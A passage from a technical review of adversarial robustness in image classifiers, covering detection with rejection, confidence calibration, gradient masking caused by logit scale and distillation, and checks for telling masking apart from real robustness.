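|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (intrinsic dimensionality) | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
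| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis distance) | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues (density and dropout) | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ of 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues (noise test) | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

None of the researchers had announced a breakthrough in classification. More likely, most of them had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as covering every attack. Even some adaptive tests gave implausible results. One MNIST detector apparently withstood L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large could often replace the image with one of another digit.

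The noise test of Roth and colleagues is an exception. Its results were plausible by this standard, but logit matching later reduced its detection rate to 0%. Implausible results are a good reason to distrust a detector, but meeting this standard is little evidence that it will survive a better attack.

The factor of two closely matches results for certified defences, whose robustness comes with a mathematical proof. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% with rejection at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

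### What the slow search leaves open

The classifier in Tramèr's proof may have to search an enormous set of images for one that the detector accepts, and no known method can do this quickly and reliably for a neural network. The proof therefore does not rule out a task with a fast robust detector but no fast robust classifier. For some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions, but the proof does not show that learning a robust detector is hard too.

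Tramèr doubts that this gap matters much for ordinary images, because nobody knows how to use extra computing time to gain robustness. Robustness seems to be limited by a shortage of training data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do far worse on new ones. The reduction needs no extra training data, so a robust detector would get around this shortage, which no classifier has done. This argument is reasonable, but it is based on experience and isn't a proof.

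The reduction also assumes that the defender finalises the system before the attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the defender see the whole batch of unlabelled test images, including any attacked ones, before finalising the network's weights. They adapted Tramèr's construction to this setting and reported 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary result they cited. A system that has to answer each image as it arrives can't use this method directly.

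### Teaching a network to be unsure

Ordinary softmax confidence fails as a detector because attacks can raise it at will. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) tries to prevent this by training the network to give lower confidence the more an attack changes the image. Standard adversarial training instead trains the network to give the right label confidently for all changes up to size ε, and doesn't cover larger ones. Stutz et al. hoped that with their method, confidence would stay low beyond ε and for other kinds of attack.

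For an image altered by δ, the training target gives the correct class a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K and every other class (1 − λ)/K, where K is the number of classes and

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 when the change uses a tenth of the budget, and 0.101 when it uses half. At half the budget, the network should assign almost equal probability to all ten classes. Each training batch contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

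Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images, without using any attacks to choose it. They rejected only 1% because they considered it unacceptable to discard many correct predictions. To succeed, an attacker needs a wrong label with high confidence, so their main attack used PGD to raise the highest probability of any wrong class. It ran for 1,000 steps from 11 starting points and undid any step that didn't help. They also ran other attacks, for a total of seven for each kind of budget, and kept the most confident adversarial example found for each image.

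Robust error here is the share of images for which the system accepts and misclassifies some version within the perturbation budget, out of all images for which it accepts at least one version within it. The clean image counts as a version, so a system that accepts it can't remove the image from the total by rejecting attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean error, no rejection | CIFAR-10 robust error, L∞ of 0.03 | CIFAR-10 robust error, L2 of 2 | SVHN robust error, L∞ of 0.03 | SVHN robust error, L2 of 2 |
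|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, half the batch clean | 16.6% | 62.7% | 98.4% | 56.0% | 99.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 68.4% | 52.2% | 39.1% | 29.0% |

All three networks used the same rejection rule. On CIFAR-10, confidence calibration did slightly worse than adversarial training against the L∞ attack used to train both, which had a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). It did much better against the L2 attack, which neither was trained on, and lost much less clean accuracy. The Mahalanobis and intrinsic-dimensionality detectors had robust errors of 94.1% and 99.0% on CIFAR-10 at the same L∞ budget, even though the attacks targeted only the classifier.

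On SVHN, the best single attack run produced a robust error of 23.6% for the calibrated network, while all the runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Because the calibrated network's error rose so much with extra runs, a better attack will probably find more errors.

### Two confidence scores together

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "true confidence" for the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose the system first rejects every image with a softmax confidence of 0.5 or less. If an accepted label is right, the true confidence equals the softmax confidence, so it is above 0.5. If the label is wrong, the predicted class has more than half the probability, which leaves less than 0.5 for the correct class. Using both scores therefore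 separates right labels from wrong ones perfectly among the accepted images.

The obvious problem is that nobody knows the correct class at test time. Pang and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network, A, on the embedding to estimate the true confidence:

rectified confidence = softmax confidence × A(x)

If the network gives "cat" a confidence of 0.8 and the correct class, "dog", 0.15, the ideal value of A is 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19. The ideal value for a correctly labelled image is 1. Pang and colleagues prove that if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the softmax confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above 0.5 for every correct label and below 0.5 for every wrong one. If A is off by up to 0.05, the softmax confidence must be above 0.526 for this guarantee to hold.

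The proof moves the difficulty into A, which is a neural network that an attacker can also try to fool. A defender can't check A's error on a new image without knowing the right label. Even in Pang and colleagues' tests, only about half of the attacked images met the theorem's conditions.

The measured gain over a plain softmax threshold was small. Under PGD at 8/255, with at most 5% of correctly classified inputs rejected, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was right on 58.2% of the CIFAR-10 images it accepted, compared with 57.3% for the softmax threshold. If the defender had known the true confidence, the figure would have been about 89%, judging by a shorter PGD attack. The distance and density detectors did worse than plain softmax, at 53% to 55%, and added almost nothing to the adversarially trained network.

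Pang and colleagues also tried five attack objectives that targeted both the label and the rectified confidence, and their method kept its small lead. In a test with no fixed budget, fooling both the classifier and the detector took an L∞ change about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone. But they required the attacked image to score above the median training image. Getting past a threshold that rejects only 5% of correct inputs should take a smaller change.

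### Making rejection cost something

All of these scores count rejecting an attacked image as a success, however little the attacker changed it. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, point out that rejecting barely altered images can cause serious inconvenience. For example, a person may have to take over if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. On MNIST, a confidence-calibrated network rejected only 1.8% of clean images and had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection at a budget of 0.4. But it could be made to reject 99.3% of the images with changes of 0.02 or less.

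Their remedy, stratified rejection, assigns a higher loss to rejecting small changes than large ones. An accepted mistake has a loss of 1. Under one of their rules, rejecting an image altered by r has a loss of (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, so with ε = 8/255 and t = 2, the loss is 0.56 at 2/255 and 0.06 at 6/255. A simpler rule assigns a loss of 1 to rejecting any change up to some fraction of ε and 0 to rejecting larger changes. For each image, the attacker picks the outcome with the higher loss, and the total robust loss is the average over images.

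Chen and colleagues also proposed a defence, which amounts to a practical version of Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction. It runs ten steps of PGD from the submitted image, within a small radius, and rejects the image if the label changes. They tested it with attacks that tried to force a rejection using a tiny change, and with others that looked for a wrong label that would survive the PGD check. They attacked the older methods more strongly too. These are the total robust losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with thresholds that reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images:

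| Defence | Only rejecting clean images costs anything | Rejecting changes up to 0.4/255 costs 1 | Gradual cost, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a softmax threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.518 |
| Adversarial training with the PGD check | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

Under the free-rejection rule, the loss is 1 minus the robust accuracy with rejection. By that measure, neither of the more elaborate confidence methods beat a softmax threshold on an adversarially trained network. On SVHN, where confidence calibration had looked clearly better than adversarial training, its loss was 0.547, compared with 0.539 for adversarial training. Chen and colleagues attribute the method's decline to their stronger attacks. They did not repeat the L2 tests in which it had its largest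 lead.

The loss of 1.000 means the attacker could defeat the confidence-calibrated network on every image, either by causing a wrong label or by forcing a rejection with a change of at most 0.4/255. An 8-bit image file can't store such a small change, so on CIFAR-10 this is a threat only if the attacker can feed unrounded pixel values directly into the network. On MNIST the corresponding change is nearly 4/255, which a file can store, and the loss still rose from 0.168 to 0.926.

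The PGD check helped, and the theory gives a rough idea of how much to expect. For two classes, Chen and colleagues prove that if every input within a distance d of the decision boundary is rejected, where d is at most ε/2, robust accuracy with rejection at ε is at least as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy at ε − d. On CIFAR-10 they used a radius of about 1.4/255, because a larger one would have rejected too many clean images. The benefit of rejection is therefore roughly the difference between facing an attack at 8/255 and facing one at 6.6/255. Achieving Tramèr's full factor of two would require a radius of 4/255, which would reject many more clean images.

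### Does better robust accuracy bring better rejection?

A more robust classifier can't necessarily detect its own errors. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared six existing kinds of adversarial training using the same networks, budgets and data. They scored rejection by the share of all inputs that a system accepts and mislabels, averaged over acceptance rates from 0% to 100%, so lower is better.

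On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training reached 68.1% accuracy, averaged over clean images and AutoAttack at 8/255, with a rejection score of 7.85 (lower is better). One recent method raised accuracy to 69.9%, but its rejection score was slightly worse, at 8.00. Higher accuracy doesn't always come with worse rejection, since the most accurate of the six methods, at 70.3%, also had the best rejection score, 7.68. But all six were still far from reliable. With the risk of error held to 5% under AutoAttack, three of the stronger methods could accept only 18% to 26% of the images.

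Sournac and colleagues improved both numbers, to 71.8% and 6.52, by changing what the network learns. Their network produces an amount of evidence for each class, adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and no evidence gives each class a probability of one third. Training uses PGD to search for the altered image whose evidence differs most from that of the clean image, and the loss penalises that difference. The system rejects an image when its probabilities are too evenly spread.

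These scores probably make rejection look easier than it is, because the main attacks targeted the label and not the uncertainty score. AutoAttack also returns the original image whenever it fails, so every correctly labelled image in the test is clean, and clean images tend to get higher confidence. The effect can be large. With Pang and colleagues' rejection rule, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 84.3% of accepted images under AutoAttack but only 58.2% under PGD.

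## How can the scale of the logits make a classifier look robust?

Multiplying every logit of a trained classifier by 100 leaves its labels and its adversarial examples unchanged, but PGD may stop finding those examples because of how the scaling changes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

### What is the gradient made of?

Take a cosine classifier whose class vectors Wₖ have length 1. Write u for the embedding divided by its length, so that logitₖ = s · Wₖ·u. For an image of class y, the loss is

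−log p_y = −logit_y + log Σⱼ exp(logitⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to a logit is pₖ for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct one. Each logit changes with u at the rate s · Wₖ, so the gradient is

s · [(p_y − 1) W_y + Σ pₖWₖ], summed over all k ≠ y

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes. Substituting this gives

gradient = s · Σ pₖ (Wₖ − W_y), summed over all k ≠ y

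Each difference Wₖ − W_y points away from the correct class y and towards wrong class k. The loss gradient adds up these differences, weighted by the probabilities, and the chain rule converts the sum into a gradient with respect to the pixels.

The quickest way to a wrong label is often to push towards the nearest wrong class alone. How closely the gradient follows that direction depends on s. For the embedding with cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first class is correct:

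| Scale s | Total probability of the two wrong classes | Share of it on the nearer wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 15 | 0.0006 | 95% |
| 64 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | over 99.99% |
| 250 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | over 99.99% |

The small totals at the bottom of the table do not by themselves hinder the attack. Under an L∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a gradient a billion times smaller produces the same step. With perfect arithmetic, a large scale would help the attacker by putting nearly all the weight on the nearer class.

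In the usual 32-bit format, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the total probability of the wrong classes falls below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which happens here at a scale of about 33. The term (p_y − 1) W_y is then zero, so the gradient no longer moves the image away from the correct class. Above a scale of about 200, the wrong-class probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and the attack doesn't change the image.

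A small scale gives the attack a poor direction, even without rounding. At s = 0.1, the gradient pushes almost equally towards both wrong classes. With ten classes, the nearest wrong class would get only about a ninth of the weight. If an image of a cat could easily become a dog, the attack also pushes it towards ship, truck and six other classes, which wastes part of the perturbation budget.

Rounding can make gradients vanish even in networks that nobody has tried to defend. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained networks to tell whether a bubble on a ballot was filled in. One filled bubble had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which makes the wrong class's probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The calculation rounded this to zero, and the gradient vanished. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. For a ResNet-20 trained only on easy marks, the gradient at the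 first PGD step was zero on all 1,000 ordinary bubbles tested.

### How does rescaling the logits expose the problem?

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was largely ineffective. Simply dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

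In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later measured how large the error was. The network's robust accuracy was 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.12% when the attack rescaled the logits at each step and 39.77% under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein also designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

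DLR = −(logit_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, with the correct class at 0.8, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(0.8 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.1), or −0.71. Multiplying all three by 15 doesn't change the loss, because the top and bottom grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is right and positive when it is wrong, so PGD tries to raise it.

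The numerator is essentially Carlini and Wagner's objective, which already avoids most of the problems caused by scale. Its gradient is s · (Wₖ − W_y) for the nearest wrong class k. This contains no probabilities, so changing the scale does not change the gradient's signs. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme scale could still mask this gradient in principle, and dividing by the denominator removes that possibility.

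They compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, using their version of PGD with an automatic step size. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with Carlini and Wagner's objective and 48.53% with DLR. The last two were usually close, but Carlini and Wagner's objective overestimated one network's robust accuracy by 21 points relative to DLR, while DLR was never more than 5 points worse.

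### Why did defensive distillation seem to work?

Defensive distillation had exploited the same weakness, apparently without its inventors realising it. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's outputs, dividing the logits by a temperature T, often between 20 and 100, in both cases. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains that the defender then sets the temperature back to 1 for use, which makes the predictions more confident.

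The second network has to produce confident probabilities even though its logits are divided by T, so it learns logits that are roughly T times larger. They stay that large when the division is removed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the total absolute size of the ten logits on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

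Carlini and Wagner then divided the logits by the temperature T again inside the attack and made two smaller changes. Against the distilled network, the attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels on average. The comparison favours the ordinary network somewhat, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled one. In their other paper, they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find.

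An attacker doesn't need to know the temperature. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) showed that a simple targeted attack is enough. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct class, and its gradient vanishes as p_y approaches 1. A targeted attack lowers −log pₜ for a chosen wrong class t. The derivative with respect to that class's logit is pₜ − 1, which is close to −1 when the network is confident in the correct class, so large logits give the targeted attack a strong gradient.

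Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, measured both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 at 3/255, with a distillation temperature of 50:

| Attack | Success on an ordinary network | Success on a distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack, untargeted | 93.5% | 15.0% |
| Iterative gradient attack, targeted | 57.4% | 57.2% |
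| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% |

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it must produce one particular label. Yet the targeted attack did four times as well as the untargeted one on the distilled network, which is a clear sign of masking.

Katzir and Elovici concluded that no defence can block the targeted gradient without stopping the network from learning, because training relies on the same gradient. But a defender can train with one function and deploy another. Tuna and colleagues used a sigmoid or tanh to squeeze each logit into a fixed range, trained the network at a high temperature, and then removed the temperature. This flattened the targeted gradient as well, and none of their six attacks succeeded on more than 4.1% of CIFAR-10 images.

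That is still masking, as Tuna and colleagues say. A sigmoid preserves the order of its inputs, so an attacker can leave it out and attack the raw logits, whose largest entry gives the same label. In their tests, Tuna and colleagues assumed that the attacker would use the model unchanged.

### Can an attack choose its own scale?

Since the scale doesn't affect the label, the attacker is free to pick a convenient one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, did this with cosines. Their attack, SI-PGD, ignores the classifier's own logits and raises

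−log [exp(s · cos θ_y) / Σₖ exp(s · cos θₖ)]

with s = 15. When they multiplied an adversarially trained network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, the accuracy under PGD changed considerably, while the accuracy under SI-PGD stayed steady.

Seven adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies 1.9 to 4.2 points lower under SI-PGD than under PGD with cross-entropy. Their accuracies were only 0.2 to 1.2 points lower under SI-PGD than under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's objective, so most of the improvement over cross-entropy didn't require cosines. Xu and colleagues suspect that the scale also inflated the PGD results for hypersphere embedding, which adds normalisation to adversarial training.

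SI-PGD gives steady results, but it isn't necessarily a strong attack. When Xu and colleagues also added a cosine term with a scale of 60 to adversarial training, the network had 58.47% robust accuracy under SI-PGD but 49.06% under AutoAttack. SI-PGD also ignores the bias and the lengths of the class vectors, so on an ordinary softmax classifier it may push inputs towards a class that isn't the easiest to reach.

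Yu and colleagues worked out which scale is best for limiting rounding errors. They rewrote the gradient in terms of the gaps between neighbouring logits, ranked from highest to lowest. The gap that matters most is the one between the top two, and its coefficient is

c · (1 − p_top)

where c is the attacker's scale and p_top is the highest probability at that scale. They treat the rounding error as having a fixed upper limit, so its relative effect is smallest when this coefficient is largest. For cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the coefficient is 0.52 at a scale of 1, peaks at 0.79 near 2.5, and falls to 0.009 at 15 and about 10⁻¹² at 64. The best scale depends on the logits, so the attack recalculates it at every step.

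Choosing the best scale for the logits lowered the measured robust accuracy of most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 by 1 to 3 points compared with cross-entropy. For the strongest network tested, it fell from 67.96% to 65.95% in 100 steps, close to AutoAttack's 65.87%. Most of the reduction came from an earlier, simpler rule by some of the same researchers, which sets the top logit's lead to 1. Choosing the best scale lowered accuracy on these networks by at most 0.2 points more than that rule did.

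Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That fits the Atzmon network, but it is less convincing for typical adversarially trained networks, which are seldom confident enough for 32-bit rounding to matter much. Rescaling also directs the attack more towards the nearest wrong class when the input is close to a boundary, because the top two logits are nearly equal there and the rule enlarges the logits. This probably accounts for part of the gain.

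Scale doesn't explain every overestimate either. One network still had 47.05% robust accuracy under the rescaled attack and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

The small-scale failure seems to have occurred in GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near a decision boundary. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the logits by 10 during a 20-step PGD attack. GAIRAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. With ordinary adversarial training, the same scaling weakened the attack, and measured accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%.

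Multiplying GAIRAT's logits probably made PGD more effective because the logits had been too close together, so PGD had been pushing towards many classes at once. Hitaj and colleagues say that the multiplication restored vanished gradients, but multiplying logits moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which makes vanishing more likely.

### Did a high training temperature make networks robust?

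In 2025, a study reported that changing one number during training could make an ordinary network almost immune to PGD. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, divided the logits by a temperature τ in the training loss and tried values from 0.1 to 100. They used no adversarial training in the main experiments. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks:

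| Training temperature τ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At τ = 100, PGD lowered the accuracy by less than one point. If the remaining 94.29% measured real robustness, the network would far exceed the best one on RobustBench, which has 75.28%. A vision transformer showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 0% to 97.87% under PGD but only from 31.69% to 38.26% under Carlini–Wagner.

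The Carlini–Wagner figures are probably too high as well. On the undefended network (τ = 1), PGD fooled the network on every image, but the Carlini–Wagner attack missed 19% of them. The attack can therefore fail on images that do have adversarial examples, so the 37% figure doesn't establish real robustness.

Xuan and colleagues used the temperature only in training. They set it to 1 for the attacks, reasoning that this would avoid weakening the attack's gradients. But the same change in temperature caused the problem in defensive distillation, which also involves training a first network. Katzir and Elovici had tested the method without the first network in 2019, training a single network at a high temperature and running it at 1. It resisted attacks about as well as full defensive distillation did.

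Xuan and colleagues explain their result differently. They argue that a high temperature τ leaves each embedding nearly equidistant from all the wrong classes, so PGD has no obvious target. They also say that the gradient is weak, because the correct class has a small probability when τ is high, and that the gradient has no noticeable component along the correct class's vector.

Some of this doesn't fit the derivation. A small probability for the correct class would increase the size of p_y − 1, and so would strengthen the gradient. In exact arithmetic, the coefficient of W_y is also equal in size to the sum of the wrong classes' coefficients. It becomes zero only when p_y rounds to 1, which is the rounding failure.

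The argument from equal distances is more serious, because Xuan and colleagues measured them. After they had put all the networks on a common range, the variation between wrong classes generally fell as τ rose to moderate values. But PGD works with the actual logits, which are probably much larger in the high-temperature networks. If two wrong classes differ by only 0.1 in an ordinary network's logits, making the logits a hundred times larger raises the difference to 10, and the nearer class gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. The distances would therefore have to be almost exactly equal to confuse the attack.

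Enlarged logits also explain the sudden jump in accuracy between τ = 10 and τ = 30. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 at τ = 1, and the lead grows in proportion to τ. At τ = 10 the lead is 100, and the nearest wrong class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. At τ = 30 the lead is 300, and the probability rounds to zero. A gradual change in the geometry of the embeddings would be more likely to raise accuracy gradually.

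In the study's plots, the logits before and after PGD were nearly identical at high temperatures. Xuan and colleagues treat this as part of the robustness, but the logits would also stay nearly the same if the gradient were zero and PGD barely moved the image in any useful direction.

They acknowledge that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks. They count DLR and FAB, two components of AutoAttack, as targeted because both aim for a particular wrong class. This concession undermines the main result, because an attacker who only wants some wrong label can run a targeted attack for each of the nine wrong classes and keep any that works.

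The temperature did have some benefits that don't depend on attacks. On CIFAR-100, raising τ from 1 to 30 increased clean accuracy from 74.58% to 78.27%, and accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur from 46.47% to 50.17%. Xuan and colleagues also tried the temperature in adversarial training, applying it only to the loss on clean images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% to 49.16% at τ = 70. Part of that gain could be real, but they tested it only with PGD, which large logits are known to make less effective.

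### Which checks separate masking from robustness?

The most direct check for a scale problem is to rescale the logits and repeat the attack. Hitaj and colleagues did this with PGD, multiplying the logits by factors from 0.01 to 100. If the accuracy drops sharply at some factor other than 1, the original result was too high. The DLR loss, Carlini and Wagner's objective, and targeted attacks on each wrong class test for much the same problem. Running PGD for longer is a poor substitute, since even 200 small steps made little difference to GAIRAT's apparent robustness.

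Raising the budget can also reveal masking. At 255/255, an attacker may replace the image with any other image, so robust accuracy should be zero. In the ballot study, a ResNet-20 trained on a mixture of easy and ambiguous marks gave these results:

| Loss used in the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

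A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. The first row must therefore reflect a failure of the attack. The test should cover several budgets, because the measured accuracy of another network in the study fell to 0% at 64/255 and then rose to 45.3% at 255/255. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress the image before classifying it, argues that robustness at a small budget is more believable if the defence consistently fails at larger ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack found every adversarial example at the small budget.

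Other checks test the gradient itself. The ballot study counted how often the gradient's largest entry was exactly zero. *Keep It Real* replaced one defence's gradient with random noise, and the attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient gave the attack little useful information.

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtered versions of the image, compared the gradient with measured changes in the loss. If v is a random direction of length 1 and h is a small step, the slope given by the gradient should be close to

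[loss(x + hv) − loss(x − hv)] / 2h

The typical mismatch between the gradient and the measured slope was between 0.001 and 0.01, and the gradient's median length was 1.67, so the gradients were neither wrong nor vanishing. Both measurements are necessary because the gradient and the measured slope are both zero when softmax has saturated, so the mismatch alone would not reveal the problem. Neither measurement would detect the small-scale failure, in which the gradient is accurate but pushes towards too many classes. Plots of the loss can also mislead. Tuna and colleagues' plot for a distilled network under an untargeted attack is flat, which is easy to mistake for the smooth surface of a robust network.

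Attacks that don't use the defended network's gradients provide an independent test for masking. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should not do better. *Fluently Lying* (2026) says the main sign of masking is that adversarial examples transferred from another network beat a white-box attack. Xu and colleagues tested one of their defended networks with a black-box attack that sees only the predicted label. The network kept 54.25% accuracy, compared with 50.60% under AutoAttack, so the black-box attack did worse, as expected. But a weak black-box attack would do worse even on a masked network, so this result doesn't rule out masking.

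*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing that includes its own testing tool, finds that no single procedure yet detects masking in every kind of system. But the effect of scale is simple to check in a cosine classifier. The tester can run PGD on the same weights with s set to 1, 5, 15 and 64, and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

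## Does changing only the final layer or the loss make a network robust?

Changing only the final layer or the loss probably does not make a network robust. Several defences train on clean images alone and change only the class vectors or the loss. Of those described below, two were tested with AutoAttack at 8/255, and both had a robust accuracy of 0%. The geometric idea behind these defences is sound, but it applies only to the last step of the computation, from the embedding to the label.

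### How far can an attack turn an embedding?

Suppose an attack moves an embedding from z to z + δ, where δ is shorter than z. The new embedding lies on a sphere of radius ‖δ‖ around z. Its direction differs most from that of z when the line from the origin just touches this sphere, which gives

angle between z and z + δ ≤ arcsin(‖δ‖/‖z‖)

If z has length 10 and δ has length 2, the direction changes by at most 11.5 degrees. If δ has length 5, the limit is 30 degrees.

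Replacing only the final layer with a cosine classifier looks promising if the classes are well separated. When ten class vectors of equal length point as far apart as possible, the angle between any two is 96.4 degrees (a cosine of −1/9). An embedding that lies exactly on its class vector must turn 48.2 degrees to reach the nearest boundary, so an attack has to move it by at least 75% of its length.

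The encoder, which is everything before the final layer, determines δ, the embedding's movement when the pixels change slightly. Nothing in the final layer limits δ. Longer embeddings don't help by themselves, because making every embedding ten times as long also makes δ ten times as long.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves a guarantee that also depends on the encoder. Suppose that, near an image, the encoder never moves the embedding more than L times as far as the image moves. If the label stays the same when the embedding moves by up to r, it also stays the same when the image moves by up to r/L. In the ten-class example, r is 7.45 for an embedding of length 10. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, so the guarantee covers the whole budget only if L is at most about 4.3. An ordinary encoder has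 no such limit. A limit isn't enough by itself, because an encoder that sends every image to the same point has an L of zero and can't classify anything.

Khan and colleagues tested a linear layer, a linear support vector machine and a nearest-prototype layer, each with an ordinary encoder and a constrained one. To constrain the encoder, they added random noise to training images and penalised the network when the embedding moved too far relative to the noise. On MNIST, under PGD at a budget of 0.20 (51/255), the prototype layer kept about 52.9% accuracy with the constrained encoder, while accuracy essentially collapsed for all three layers with the ordinary encoder. Random noise seldom points in the direction an attacker would choose, so the constraint does not guarantee robustness, and the researchers describe the robustness as empirical.

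### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The best-known attempt to get robustness from the loss alone is the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. They began with earlier evidence that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Since they could not add images, they tried to pack the embeddings of each class closer together, so that every embedding would have many training examples nearby. The loss is

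½‖z − μ_y‖²

where μ_y is the centre for the correct class y. Pang and colleagues fix all the centres before training, give them length 10 and spread them as widely as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Ten are 14.9 apart. The finished network picks the class with the nearest centre.

The theory concerns sample density, the number of training embeddings in a small region divided by the region's volume. All embeddings of a class with loss C lie on a sphere of radius √(2C) around its centre, so the density is proportional to

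N_k · p_k(C) / C^((d−1)/2)

Here N_k is the number of training images in class k, p_k(C) is the density of their losses at C, and d is the number of entries in the embedding. With 64 entries, halving C multiplies the sample density by about three billion if p_k(C) stays the same.

Softmax does not pull embeddings towards a centre in this way, and it rewards longer embeddings, which spreads them thinly. Pang and colleagues also argue that softmax-type losses split each class into groups by each image's most likely wrong label. That leaves roughly 500 training images per group on CIFAR-10, instead of 5,000, and fewer than two on ImageNet.

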